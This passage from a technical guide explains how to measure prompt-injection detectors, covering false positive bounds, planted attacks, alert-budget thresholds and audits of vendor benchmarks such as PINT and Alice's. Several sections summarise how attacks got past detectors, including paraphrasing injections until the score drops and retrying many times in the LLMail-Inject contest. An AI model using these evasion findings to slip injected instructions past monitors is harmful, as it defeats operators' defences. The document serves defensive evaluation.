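4. Calculate the FPR.
5. Plant test attacks to estimate recall.
6. Choose a threshold that produces no more alerts than the team can handle.
7. Freeze the detector and the threshold.
8. Check both on later traffic.

You can usually estimate the false positive rate fairly precisely, but recall and the attack rate are much less certain because nobody has a list of the real attacks the detector missed.

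### Running the detector without blocking

In a shadow test, the detector scores every input, but the application ignores the scores. Blocking would distort the measurement, since users whose requests failed would reword them or give up. The detector stops no attacks during the test, so the operator should leave any existing protections on.

The log should record the detector's score, not just whether it passed a threshold, so that the operator can try any threshold afterwards. It should also record the channel, the time, the detector's version and the text exactly as the detector received it. The test should run long enough to include regular cycles such as month-end invoices. Two to four weeks is a reasonable start.

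Each channel needs its own sample because a detector's FPR can differ between them. For example, when Chen and colleagues gave BrowseSafe-Guard's text detector different text versions of the same web pages, its FPR ranged from 1.4% to 7.4%. A random sample of all traffic may also contain too few inputs from a rare channel. If 2% of inputs are tool results, a sample of 3,000 will include only about 60.

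### Privacy limits on the logs

Logged inputs can contain medical details, passwords and private messages. Contracts and data protection law may restrict who can read them, for what purpose, and how long they can be kept. European law, for example, forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

Replacing names and account numbers before annotators see a text protects the people in it. The detector has to score the original first, because the edited text may get a different score. Once the annotators have finished, the operator can delete the text and keep only the score, label and channel. But nobody can then run a new version of the detector on the old inputs, so the new version needs its own shadow test.

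Some operators can read inputs only from employees or consenting users, who may write differently from everyone else. Comparing the detector's scores on these inputs with its scores on all traffic gives a rough check for such differences without anyone reading other users' text.

### Labelling the sample

The annotators should work from a written definition of an attack, label independently and not see the detector's scores. A third person can settle disagreements.

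Percentage agreement is almost useless here because nearly every input is benign. The two annotators who checked hard benign prompts for Shire and Kim agreed on 199 of 200 benign labels, but they would have agreed on about 97% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It was 0.85 for the benign label but only 0.53 for whether a prompt was related to security. The sample was small, so the 95% interval for the disagreement rate on the benign label runs from 0.1% to 2.8%.

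Annotators can estimate the FPR by reading only the flagged inputs. When attacks are rare, almost all inputs are benign, so the total number of inputs can stand in for the number of benign ones. If the detector flags 960 of a million logged inputs and annotators judge 900 of those to be harmless, the FPR is about 900 in a million, or 0.09%.

Labeling mistakes therefore matter more on flagged inputs. Suppose a detector flags 10 of 10,000 benign inputs, and annotators mislabel five flagged attacks as benign. The measured false positive rate is then 0.15% instead of 0.1%.

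### How many benign inputs are enough

An operator with a new application, or with permission to use only a few inputs, may find no false positives at all. That doesn't mean the FPR is zero. If the true FPR is *F*, the chance of no false positives in *n* independent benign inputs is (1 − *F*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives:

upper bound on FPR ≈ 3 / *n*

This rule gives the 0.9% limit mentioned earlier for NotInject's 339 prompts. A claim of 0.1% needs about 3,000 inputs. The bound rises with every false positive found:

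| False positives found | 95% upper bound on FPR | Inputs needed to claim 0.1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 / *n* | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0 / *n* | 17,000 |

A good detector will often fail the test with the smallest sample in the table. If its true FPR is 0.05%, half the claimed limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false positives on 3,000 inputs. With 10,500 inputs and up to five false positives allowed, its chance of passing rises to 57%.

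The bounds assume that the inputs are independent and come from the traffic the claim is about. If 500 employees receive the same newsletter, the detector will probably flag every copy or none, so the 500 copies count as roughly one input. Making the claim separately for each of four channels requires 3,000 inputs per channel, or 12,000 in all.

### The Enron check in LLMail-Inject

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a check of this kind on the defenses in their email contest. They had set each defense to keep its FPR below 5%, using an earlier test set and 300 synthetic emails. They then applied the same thresholds and prompts to 1,000 random emails from Enron, which were longer and full of forwarded threads, signatures and ordinary requests such as "please send the report". The ranges below are calculated from their results.

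| Defense | FPR on 1,000 Enron emails | 95% range for the true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.0% | up to 0.3% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 4.0% | 3.0–5.4% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 5.7% | 4.4–7.3% |
| Language-model judge | 5.0% | 3.8–6.5% |
| Flag from any of them | 10.0% | 8.3–12.0% |

The text classifier clearly met the 5% target. The ranges for the other three individual defenses all include 5%, so 1,000 emails are too few to tell whether they met it. Even the classifier's perfect result is consistent with an FPR of 0.3%, which would mean 150 false alarms a day on 50,000 daily emails.

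The judge had flagged none of the synthetic emails, so they were a poor guide to its behavior on real ones. Adding the separate FPRs gives 14.7%, not the combined FPR, because the defenses flagged some of the same emails, so an operator who plans to use several detectors together should test the combination. An operator's own emails would be a better sample than Enron's, which come from another company and are more than twenty years old.

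### Planting attacks to estimate recall

Live traffic may contain only a few known attacks, so the operator has to supply some. Operators usually copy benign inputs from the logs, insert attacks into the copies, and use a test account to send them through the same converters and chunking as real traffic. The attacks should come from sources the detector's maker didn't train on.

Every set of planted attacks also needs harmless passages inserted in the same places and format. Kale and Vishwanath ran this kind of test on probes for six open models. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged 92–98% of harmless texts formatted like injections and 41–80% of conversations containing no injection. An operator who planted only attacks would have measured high recall and missed these false positives.

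The margin of error on a detector's catch rate depends on the number of distinct attacks in the test set, not the number of rows. If the detector catches about 60% of the attacks, the 95% margin is roughly 10 percentage points with 100 attacks, 5 with 400 and 2 with 2,000.

### From an alert budget to a threshold

In this example with invented numbers, an application receives 50,000 inputs a day and its security team can review 50 alerts a day, or 0.1% of inputs. During a 20-day shadow test, the detector scores a million inputs. The team also plants 400 different attacks in a separate copy of the system.

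| Threshold | Alerts in 20 days | Alerts per day | Planted attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 300 | 340 (85%) |
| 0.9 | 2,400 | 120 | 292 (73%) |
| 0.98 | 960 | 48 | 232 (58%) |
| 0.995 | 400 | 20 | 160 (40%) |

The team can fill in the alert columns without labels by counting the scores above each threshold. The lowest threshold within the budget is 0.98. With an average of 48 alerts a day, the count would still exceed 50 on about a third of days, even if alerts arrived independently. If 50 is a hard daily limit, the team should aim for an average of about 37.

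The team then reads all 960 alerts at the 0.98 threshold and finds 60 real attacks and 900 false alarms. If the detector catches real attacks as often as planted ones, the expected number of misses is:

attacks in total = 60 / 0.58 ≈ 103

missed attacks = 103 − 60 = 43, or about two a day

Given the margin of error on the 58% recall, the estimated number of missed attacks ranges from about 35 to 53. That range reflects only the sampling error from testing 400 attacks. If recall on real attacks were 30%, the same 60 detections would imply 140 misses.

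Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would catch about 15 more attacks over the 20 days and add 1,440 alerts, or roughly 90 for each additional attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an attack could do. The calculation is the same for a detector that blocks automatically, except that the limit is the number of harmless requests the operator is willing to block.

An operator can also divide the alert budget among channels and set a threshold for each. A channel through which an attacker could make the system send money should probably get more than its share of the alerts.

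### Looking for missed attacks

The team can't tell from the 960 alerts how many attacks scored below 0.98. If it read only alerts, a detector that caught 60 of 65 attacks would look the same as one that caught 60 of 6,000. If the team later retrained the detector on those alerts, the training data would include none of the attacks the detector had missed.

To look for misses, the team has to read some unflagged inputs. A purely random sample would be inefficient because most missed attacks probably score higher than typical benign text. The team can instead divide the inputs into score bands, read a larger share of the higher bands, and give each labelled input a weight:

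weight = inputs in the band / inputs labelled in the band

Here is how it might turn out for the same million inputs:

| Score | Inputs | Labelled | Weight | Attacks found | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or more | 960 | 960 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 to 0.98 | 5,040 | 1,008 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 44,000 | 1,100 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Below 0.1 | 950,000 | 2,500 | 380 | 0 | 0 |
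| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,568 | | 65 | 120 |

Recall is 60 out of 120, or 50%, with the weights, but would appear to be 60 out of 65, or 92%, without them. The weighted figure is reasonably close to the 58% from planted attacks, but recall could be much lower if the sample missed attacks in the bottom band. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no attacks in 2,500 inputs is compatible with up to 0.12% of that band being attacks. That would be 1,140 attacks, which would reduce recall to about 5%.

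The bottom band is also a likely place for misses. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found that the attacks missed by three released detectors had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.007. A team that read only inputs just below a threshold of 0.98 would never have seen them. Biswas points out that the scores were low partly because the study's thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, and every miss had to score below them. But the average missed attack scored 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold.

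To search more inputs with less reading, the team could run a different kind of detector, such as a language-model judge, on 100,000 random inputs from the bottom band and read everything it flags. If none of those are attacks, the upper bound drops from 1,140 to about 30. The new bound covers only attacks the judge can detect, so the team should still read a few hundred inputs that neither detector flagged.

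### Estimating the attack rate from the flag rate

An operator can also estimate prevalence without reading any alerts. The flag rate combines correct detections and false alarms, so rearranging it gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

If the detector flags 0.5% of inputs, its FPR is 0.4% and its recall is 60%, then prevalence is 0.1 / 59.6, or 0.17%. The result is fragile because it depends on a small difference between two small numbers:

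| FPR | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.34% |
| 0.4% | 0.17% |
| 0.5% | 0% |
| 0.6% | Negative, which is impossible |

Measuring an FPR of 0.4% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 15,300 benign inputs. Even then, the estimate could be anything from zero to 0.34%. An FPR borrowed from a public benchmark would be worse, since its error could easily exceed the whole difference.

Labeling a sample of alerts gives a steadier estimate. Suppose the operator labels 1,000 random alerts from the same detector and 20% are attacks. Since the detector flags 0.5% of inputs, detected attacks make up 0.1% of all inputs. Dividing by 60% recall again gives an estimated attack rate of 0.17%. The margin of error from the 1,000 labels is only about 0.02 percentage points, but the estimate still depends on the recall figure. It would double if the detector caught only 30% of real attacks.

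### Why a threshold does not transfer

A threshold such as 0.98 applies only to the version of the detector it was chosen for. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the validation set. The five thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. DistilBERT's ranged from 0.112 to 0.664, while the word-frequency model's was 0.518 every time. The same method gave 0.986 for DeBERTa-PI and 0.002 for Protect AI's detector.

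The five DeBERTa runs still performed about equally well on the main test, because F1 barely changed over a wide range of thresholds. The spread therefore doesn't show that the detector was unreliable on familiar data. However, an operator who installs a retrained version and keeps the old threshold could get a very different number of alerts.

A detector's threshold doesn't reliably carry over to different inputs. Biswas set the thresholds of three detectors to give each an FPR of 1% on the 399 benign prompts in deepset's list, then tested them on other data without changing the thresholds. Two of these tests used emails and tables from BIPIA. One had 60 attacks that inserted scams or misinformation, and the other had 150 that told the model to change its output, for example by encoding it or replacing words with emoji. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed, then the FPR.

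| Test data | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset, used to set the threshold | 55% / 1.0% | 53% / 1.0% | 84% / 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% / 1.3% | 1% / 16.6% | 8% / 19.6% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65% / 39.7% | 22% / 14.5% | 90% / 2.7% |
| Output changes in documents | 69% / 39.7% | 69% / 14.5% | 97% / 2.7% |
| NotInject | No attacks / 46.0% | No attacks / 19.2% | No attacks / 13.0% |

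An operator who expected 1% false alarms from Protect AI's detector would have got 40% on these documents. The data used to set the threshold may be part of the reason. According to Behring, Protect AI trained on deepset's list, and benign prompts from training could get unusually low scores, which would make the threshold too low for other text. However, the detector's 55% miss rate on that same list doesn't fit this explanation very well. The sample was also small, with 399 prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate meant only about four false alarms.

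Biswas then reset the thresholds using benign text from each new test, which brought the FPR back to 1%. The share of output-changing attacks missed rose to 99% for Protect AI's detector and 96% for the larger Prompt Guard 2. These detectors often scored harmless documents as high as attacks, so no threshold could separate the two.

A language-model judge in the same study had a problem that was easier to fix. At its frozen threshold it missed 80.5% of the output-changing attacks, but its FPR on the documents was only 0.1% and its AUROC was 0.909. It ranked most attacks above most benign documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them. When a detector misses many planted attacks, the operator can tell which problem it has by measuring how much of the alert budget it uses. If it uses little, lowering the threshold should help, but if it has already used up the budget, the operator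 needs a different detector.

These results come from a single source of documents, and the test inputs were short, with a median of 19 tokens. They are much better evidence that a threshold can fail on new data than of the exact failure rate on an operator's email.

### Ranking scores and low false positive rates

The ranking of detectors can also change at a low FPR, as it did on the PromptShield benchmark. It also changed on all three test collections that Akinrele and Gowda used, which contain 768, 678 and 3,986 prompts and are each half attacks. For each collection, the table shows the detector with the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign inputs) and one that did better at an FPR of 1%. Two of the detectors have rules that look for signs such as an attempt to override earlier instructions.

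| Test collection | Detector | Macro-F1 | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and Alpaca | DeBERTa | 0.753 | 0.854 | 33.7% |
| HarmBench and Alpaca | RoBERTa with rules | 0.749 | 0.867 | 45.6% |
| Attack list and NotInject | Word-frequency model | 0.808 | 0.923 | 23.2% |
| Attack list and NotInject | DeBERTa | 0.731 | 0.878 | 35.2% |
| Qualifire | Embedding model with rules | 0.730 | 0.803 | 6.3% |
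| Qualifire | RoBERTa with rules | 0.637 | 0.812 | 11.8% |

On the NotInject test, the detector with the higher AUROC also catches fewer attacks at a 1% FPR. But that comparison is uncertain, because DeBERTa's recall had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over three training runs, and a 1% FPR on 339 benign prompts is about three false positives. The HarmBench difference is much more consistent between runs.

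Even the low recall figures are probably higher than an operator would get. Akinrele and Gowda read them from each test's own curve, which amounts to choosing the threshold after seeing the test data. For macro-F1, they used a threshold from separate validation data, but that data had only 41 benign prompts. With a single false positive, the FPR is 2.4%, so the validation set is too small for setting a threshold at a 1% FPR.

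It is better to set the threshold using benign traffic from the application itself. With thresholds set this way, Kale and Vishwanath's probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in applications seen during training. Probes trained without harmless look-alikes of attacks still caught 91%, although they had raised many false alarms at the default threshold. In new applications, the probes trained with look-alikes kept false alarms low, but how many attacks they caught depended on the model and on how the threshold was set.

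### Checking the frozen threshold on later data

The shadow test makes the threshold look slightly better than it is, because the team picked it to suit that traffic. A fair check needs data from a later period. Before looking at any of that data, the team should write down the threshold, the detector's version, how the system converts and splits documents, and which results would count as a failure.

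In the invented example, the threshold of 0.98 should produce about 480 alerts over the next 10 days. If alerts were independent, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 45. A total of 700 would mean something had changed, and reading a sample of the extra alerts would show whether it was a new kind of newsletter or a wave of attacks. Real alerts come in clusters, so the total normally varies more than this, and the daily counts from the shadow test give a better idea of how much.

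Recall can fall while the alert count stays the same, because new attacks that the detector misses add no alerts. The team therefore also needs to repeat the planted attacks with some new ones and label another sample of unflagged inputs. If the check fails and the team picks a new threshold, it needs another stretch of later data to test it. The whole procedure is worth repeating after any update to the detector and whenever the application gains a channel.

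### What planted attacks cannot establish about real attackers

Recall on planted attacks covers only the attacks somebody thought to plant, so it leaves out any technique that nobody on the team knows. It also doesn't measure how often real attackers use each technique, and the number of attacks planted is unrelated to how common attacks are in real traffic.

Real attackers can change their methods after a failure. In LLMail-Inject, one version of the text classifier caught 60.4% of the working attacks from the main phase but only 42.5% of those from the second phase, when participants had to find attacks unlike the earlier ones. The judge's catch rate fell less, from 99.4% to 96.5%, and some versions of TaskTracker caught a larger share of the later attacks than of the earlier ones.

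Biswas tested a simple automated form of adaptation. A language model wrote four paraphrases of each of 91 injections, and the attacker kept the one the detector scored lowest. The share of injections missed rose from 59% to 99% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and from 65% to 87% for Protect AI's detector. But the rewritten injections worked less often on a small open model, succeeding 15–20% of the time compared with 38.5% for the originals.

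Attackers can also keep trying. Teams that eventually beat a defense in the contest's main phase needed an average of 89 attempts against the text classifier and 506 against the judge, though the number varied enormously between teams. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it. An operator can measure resistance to repeated attempts by asking people to attack a copy of the system for a fixed number of hours, with feedback after each attempt, and recording how many attempts they need.

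## Judging a published detector score

A buyer can find false positive rates (FPRs) of 0.4%, 10% and 15% for the same model, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detector. The rates differ mostly because each test uses different benign inputs, so the buyer has to work out which test is closest to their own traffic.

### One detector, several scores

Scores are comparable only if the tests used the same model at the same threshold, and a detector's name doesn't always identify the model. "Prompt Guard" can mean the first version, which flagged nearly everything in NotInject, or either size of the second. According to *Prompt Guard*, a page in Mozilla AI's documentation, the larger model (86M) is multilingual and the smaller one (22M) is for English. The figures below are all for the 86M model. Shire and Kim used a threshold of 0.5, as did Lan and colleagues. Fomin doesn't state a threshold for this model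 but presumably used the default, which is equivalent to 0.5.

| Benign inputs | Number | FPR of Prompt Guard 2 86M |
|---|---|---|
| Five general corpora in Fomin's benchmark | 40,922 | 0.4% |
| Ordinary test prompts in PIDS-Bench | 1,848 | about 0.05% (inferred from F1 and recall) |
| Hard benign prompts in PIDS-Bench | 1,472 | 15.2% |
| Reformatted hard benign prompts in PIDS-Bench | 999 | 33.2% |
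| eBay cohort | 5,630 | 10.0% |

Prompt Guard 2 rarely flagged ordinary text in either benchmark that included it. The eBay figure isn't independent of PIDS-Bench, which supplied 5,488 of the 5,630 benign inputs. The PIDS-Bench test and stress sets have about 6,500 benign rows, and false alarms on the hard and reformatted prompts alone amount to 8.5% of those rows. If the eBay team drew on these sets in roughly their original proportions, the share of hard and reformatted prompts explains most of the 10%.

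The mix of attack datasets may not explain why Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of Fomin's indirect injections but only 6.8% of the attacks in the eBay cohort. BIPIA supplied most of the attacks in both. Even if every attack the detector caught in the eBay cohort came from BIPIA, its recall on BIPIA would be only 7.9%. With that recall on BIPIA, it would have to catch about 79% of the LLMail-Inject attacks in Fomin's data to average 37.3%. That is possible, but Fomin doesn't report this detector's recall for each dataset. The two teams may also have prepared the text differently, since Fomin added a label for each speaker and cut long inputs into chunks.

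Version 2 of Protect AI's detector, run at its default setting, shows a similar contrast. It catches 85.8% of attacks on PIDS-Bench, with an F1 of 0.90, but 8% of the indirect injections in Fomin's data. The type of attack explains much of this, since PIDS-Bench consists largely of attacks typed at chatbots, and the detector caught 73.6% of Fomin's jailbreaks. Truncation could also have contributed, because Fomin's BIPIA attacks are always at the end of the text and would be lost if the software cut off the end of long inputs. Fomin describes splitting inputs into chunks for Prompt Guard 2 but not for Protect AI's model. Rerunning the test with the attacks at the start would show whether truncation affected the result.

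deepset's detector caught 99.8% of the attacks in the same data, which would make an excellent headline, but it also flagged 82.4% of the benign inputs. (Fomin calls the model "v2", which isn't part of its published name, so the version is slightly uncertain.) Johnston (2025), in *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary*, reports 95.5% recall and an FPR of 77.0% on different data. Li and Liu also found high recall and an FPR of 66% on general benign prompts. When three tests agree this closely, the problem is probably the detector and not the choice of examples.

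A comparison within a single paper also needs checking. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, writes in the introduction that probes beat Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at a matched FPR. The results in the appendix contradict this:

| Attacks | Prompt Guard 2 at 0.4% FPR | Fomin's probe at 0.4% FPR | Fomin's probe at 6.8% FPR (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 69.7% |
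| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 71.2% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 66.7% |
| Extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 79.2% |

The probe's lead on indirect injections came from a threshold that produced 17 times as many false alarms. The claim still holds against the other two detectors compared, Llama Guard and a Llama model used as a judge.

### Lakera's PINT benchmark

Lakera, which sells a detector called Lakera Guard, also runs a benchmark called PINT (Prompt Injection Test). At launch it had 3,007 English inputs in five categories:

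- attacks from public datasets
- attacks from Lakera's own database, including some from its Gandalf game
- benign inputs that resemble attacks
- real user messages to chatbots
- public documents from the internet

Lakera expected later versions of PINT to add other languages, more complex attacks and new categories. Scores from different years may therefore come from different datasets, so a PINT score needs a date.

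It also needs a formula, which Lakera's launch announcement doesn't include. Lakera describes the aim as detecting true positives while minimizing false negatives. Those are the same thing, so it presumably meant false positives. Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications*, a product page, advertises a PINT score of 97.7%. To see why the formula matters, take an invented test with 600 attacks and 2,400 benign inputs, in which a detector catches 540 attacks and flags 9 benign inputs:

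| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of all inputs classified correctly | 97.7% |
| Average of recall and the share of benign inputs let through | 94.8% |
| F1 | 94.0% |

Some leaderboards publish how they combine scores. HiveTrace uses a harmonic mean, which pulls the result toward the lower score. In Fomin's data, deepset's detector has 99.8% recall and lets through 17.6% of benign inputs. The ordinary average of those two figures is 58.7%, but the harmonic mean is about 30%. The harmonic mean therefore gives a low score to a detector that flags everything. It doesn't help much with low FPRs, since a detector with 95% recall and a 5% FPR would still score 95%.

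Lakera writes that PINT's ratio of attacks to benign inputs closely matches what it sees in the real world, but gives no counts. If 1% of the inputs were attacks, PINT would have had about 30 attacks at launch, very few for a test of "a wide variety" of techniques. Either Lakera sees an attack rate much higher than 1%, or the test is too small to measure recall well.

The same product page claims an FPR of 0.16% without naming any test data. Li and Liu measured 9.1% for Lakera Guard in 2024 on benign prompts from PINT and WildGuard. The two figures could both be right if the 0.16% comes from customer traffic or a later version of the product. But a buyer can't use a rate without knowing which inputs the detector was tested on and how many there were. If the 0.16% comes from three false positives in 1,875 inputs, the true rate could be as high as 0.41%, whereas 1,600 in a million would give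 a precise estimate.

### Private or public test data

Lakera keeps the PINT inputs private so that nobody can train on them. This is a real advantage over public lists.

Keeping PINT private only partly prevents detector makers from training on its inputs. One category comes from public datasets and another includes prompts from a public Gandalf dataset, so any detector maker may already have trained on some of them. Lakera promises never to train Lakera Guard directly on PINT inputs, but it builds the product from Gandalf data, open-source data and its own threat database, which are also the sources of PINT's attacks. PINT may therefore test Lakera Guard on new examples from the sources used to build it, while competitors don't have the same access to Lakera's database.

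A private test set also prevents outsiders from checking the labels, looking for duplicates or reading the inputs that a detector got wrong. Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, a webinar announcement, calls the benchmark open-source, but only the testing code is. Lakera invites researchers to request access to the data. Shire and Kim make a similar complaint about Protect AI's detector and DeBERTa-PI, whose developers report scores on private test sets that aren't frozen and that nobody else can verify.

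Private data can also leak through testing. To score a competitor's hosted detector, the tester has to send the inputs to the competitor's servers, and the competitor could keep them.

A reasonable compromise is to publish a random sample of a few hundred labeled inputs, keep the rest private, and have an organization that sells no detector run the tests. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre comes close to being such an organization for general AI safety. Its researchers built GuardBench from 40 datasets, five of them new. Lakera later released a fully open benchmark, b3, with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, but b3 tests the language model inside an agent rather than a detector.

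Even when testing is independent, companies choose which results to publicize, and a company whose models rank poorly has little reason to write about it. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, for example, announced the GuardBench results after IBM's models took the top places.

### When the vendor runs the test

Vendors tend to win their own benchmarks, even when they are honest. A vendor trains its detector on its own definition of an attack, often with data similar to the test data, and is unlikely to publish a benchmark that it lost.

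Even a careful vendor can build an unfair comparison. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* documents its test datasets and includes a leakage check. It also places the company's Gate AI ahead of Lakera Guard on a chart of F1 against FPR, using an average of each system's published third-party results. Those averages can cover different datasets for different systems. The accompanying preprint, *Gate AI Prompt Injection Benchmark*, lists ad hoc datasets, undisclosed thresholds, tuning for each dataset and inconsistent labels as reasons published results are hard to compare. The chart has all of these problems because it uses competitors' published numbers.

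Knostic, another security company, misread its own FPR. In *Getting More Out of Prompt Injection Detection*, Evron reports an FPR of 0.002 for its detector and interprets this as one false positive for every 500 detections, but it means one for every 500 *benign inputs*. The next table converts this rate to false positives per detection, assuming the detector catches every attack.

| Share of attacks | Correct flags per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | One flag in how many is false |
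|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 1,000 | 501 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,980 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,998 | 1.5 |

Evron's reading is right only when about half the inputs are attacks. At 0.1%, two flags in three would be false.

Evron also reports about 99% accuracy for Knostic's detector, compared with 90% for the first version of Protect AI's detector and 84% for deepset's. Knostic trained its detector on a pool of 17 public datasets, and Evron doesn't describe a test on any source outside that pool. The other two detectors didn't have this advantage. One of the 17 datasets is also a later version of one that HiddenLayer advises against using because of label noise, so some of the measured errors may be due to incorrect labels.

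The test is still informative about the older detectors. Their makers had published accuracies of 99.99% and 99.14%, and Knostic couldn't reproduce either one. Knostic benefits when its competitors score low, but deepset's detector did badly in the other tests too.

Splunk, which sells monitoring software, offers a prompt-injection evaluator that can use either a language-model judge or an alternative called Luna. Splunk presents results for GPT-4.1 as the judge, but not for Luna, on the test split of one public dataset, safe-guard, and warns that performance may vary by use case.

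Splunk counts "Tell me how to rob a bank" as a prompt injection, along with role-play, encoded attacks and commands to ignore instructions. The attacks in safe-guard mostly manipulate the model's context, so the dataset is a poor test of Splunk's broad definition. It is also fairly easy. Fomin's probe classified 96.7% of it correctly without training on it, but no more than 79% of any other dataset containing both classes. The test split has 2,060 prompts, and about 1,440 are benign if the ratio matches the rest of the dataset. Even a judge that flagged none of those could have a true FPR of 0.2%.

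Splunk also warns that a model provider's content filter may block an attack before it reaches the judge. An operator should ask how the test counted blocked requests and how the product handles them in use.

### An audit, with Alice's benchmark as the example

Alice tested its own detector and five others on more than 28,000 prompts. Johnston concludes in a summary that Alice's detector is the most reliable choice for companies launching AI applications worldwide. The order of these checks matters because a problem with the labels or sources can make every later number meaningless.

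1. Label definition. The buyer should compare what counts as an attack with what each detector is meant to catch. Johnston includes prompts that lead a model to produce hate speech or misinformation. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 for explicit attempts to override instructions, so some of its misses may fall outside its purpose.

2. Sources of each class. Johnston names two kinds of benign prompt and two kinds of attack, but not who wrote them or where they came from. The benign prompts include harmless questions with risky words, such as one asking how a DDoS attack works, which makes the test more useful. Without the sources, a buyer can't tell whether writing style gives away the label.

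3. Formats. The test covers prompts in 13 languages. Johnston doesn't mention emails, web pages or tool outputs, so the scores shouldn't be used for an assistant that reads them. ("Indirect phrasing", one of the techniques on Johnston's list, means disguising a request with metaphors. It isn't indirect injection.)

4. Overlap with training. Johnston doesn't discuss this. A buyer should ask Alice whether the same people or methods produced both the test and the detector's training data.

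5. Class counts. Johnston doesn't give them, but the published rates are enough to recover the ratio:

   attacks / benign inputs = [precision / (1 − precision)] × (FPR / recall)

For Alice's detector this is (0.890 / 0.110) × (0.054 / 0.826) = 0.53, so about 35% of the prompts were attacks. The other five detectors' rows give almost the same result, which suggests that all six were tested on the same mixture. That means roughly 9,700 of the 28,000 prompts were attacks and 18,300 were benign.

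The share of prompts that are attacks may differ between languages. deepset's detector has an F1 of 0.558 overall but 0.70–0.71 in Chinese, Dutch and French. A detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.71 if 55% of the prompts were attacks, so these three languages may have had a higher share of attacks.

6. Version and threshold. Johnston gives no thresholds and doesn't say which size of Prompt Guard 2 Alice tested. If it was the English-only model, its weak results in other languages are no surprise. The table of results by language has a column for "Llama Guard 2" instead, which sounds like Meta's separate classifier for harmful content.

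7. FPR with its interval. On about 18,300 benign prompts, a 5.4% FPR has a 95% interval of 5.1–5.7%, or wider if many prompts are near-copies. Sampling error is therefore a minor concern here. Azure's detector has a lower FPR, 2.8%, but catches only 27.3% of attacks. A fair comparison would need the recall of Alice's detector at Azure's FPR.

8. Results by source. Johnston's summary pools the ordinary benign prompts with the risky-sounding ones. The 5.4% could mean that the detector flags 5.4% of both, or 1% of ordinary prompts and 30% of risky-sounding ones if the latter are 15% of the benign set.

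The last calculation is precision at realistic attack rates, using each detector's published recall and FPR:

| Detector | Recall | FPR | Published precision | Precision at 1% attacks | Precision at 0.1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 82.6% | 5.4% | 89.0% | 13.4% | 1.5% |
| Azure | 27.3% | 2.8% | 83.8% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 51.1% | 7.0% | 79.3% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| Bedrock | 46.3% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
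| Protect AI | 72.3% | 27.5% | 58.0% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| deepset | 95.5% | 77.0% | 39.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Alice's detector stays in first place at any prevalence because the order depends only on recall divided by FPR. But although its precision was 89% on the benchmark, it would raise about 65 false alarms for every real attack it catches when 0.1% of inputs are attacks. An application with few risky-sounding prompts could see fewer false alarms. Alice's benchmark supports the claim that its detector had the best precision and F1 on Alice's own mixture of prompts. It doesn't show that the detector is reliable enough to block traffic automatically, or that it would lead on another company's data.

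### A one-page reporting template

Benchmark authors could save buyers most of this work by publishing two short tables. The first describes the test.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, date and file checksums; who built it and whether they sell a detector |
| Attack definition | Whether jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and failed attempts count |
| Sources | For each source: class, origin, how the text was made, number of rows and number of distinct originals |
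| Formats | Channels, languages and range of lengths |
| Labels | Who labeled the data, how often they agreed and the estimated error rate |
| Overlap | How related rows were kept together, and any sources shared with a detector's training data |
| Access | Which parts are public, and how outsiders can check the rest |
| Detector | Exact name, version, size and test date |
| Processing | Added text, chunking and truncation; how refusals and failures were counted |
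| Threshold | The value, the data used to choose it and whether it was the same for every source |

The second table gives results by source, with counts so that readers can calculate their own intervals. This example uses Prompt Guard 2 86M on PIDS-Bench at a threshold of 0.5, with counts inferred from Shire and Kim's published rates. The precision columns combine the first row's recall with each row's FPR, as if all benign traffic resembled that row's source. The reformatted set has three versions of each of 333 prompts, so its true interval is wider than the one shown.

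| Source | Class | Flagged / tested | Rate (95% interval) | Precision at 1% attacks | Precision at 0.1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Attack | 764 / 2,070 | 36.9% (34.9–39.0%) | – | – |
| Main test | Benign | 1 / 1,848 | 0.05% (0–0.3%) | 87% | 41% |
| Hard benign | Benign | 223 / 1,472 | 15.2% (13.4–17.1%) | 2.4% | 0.2% |
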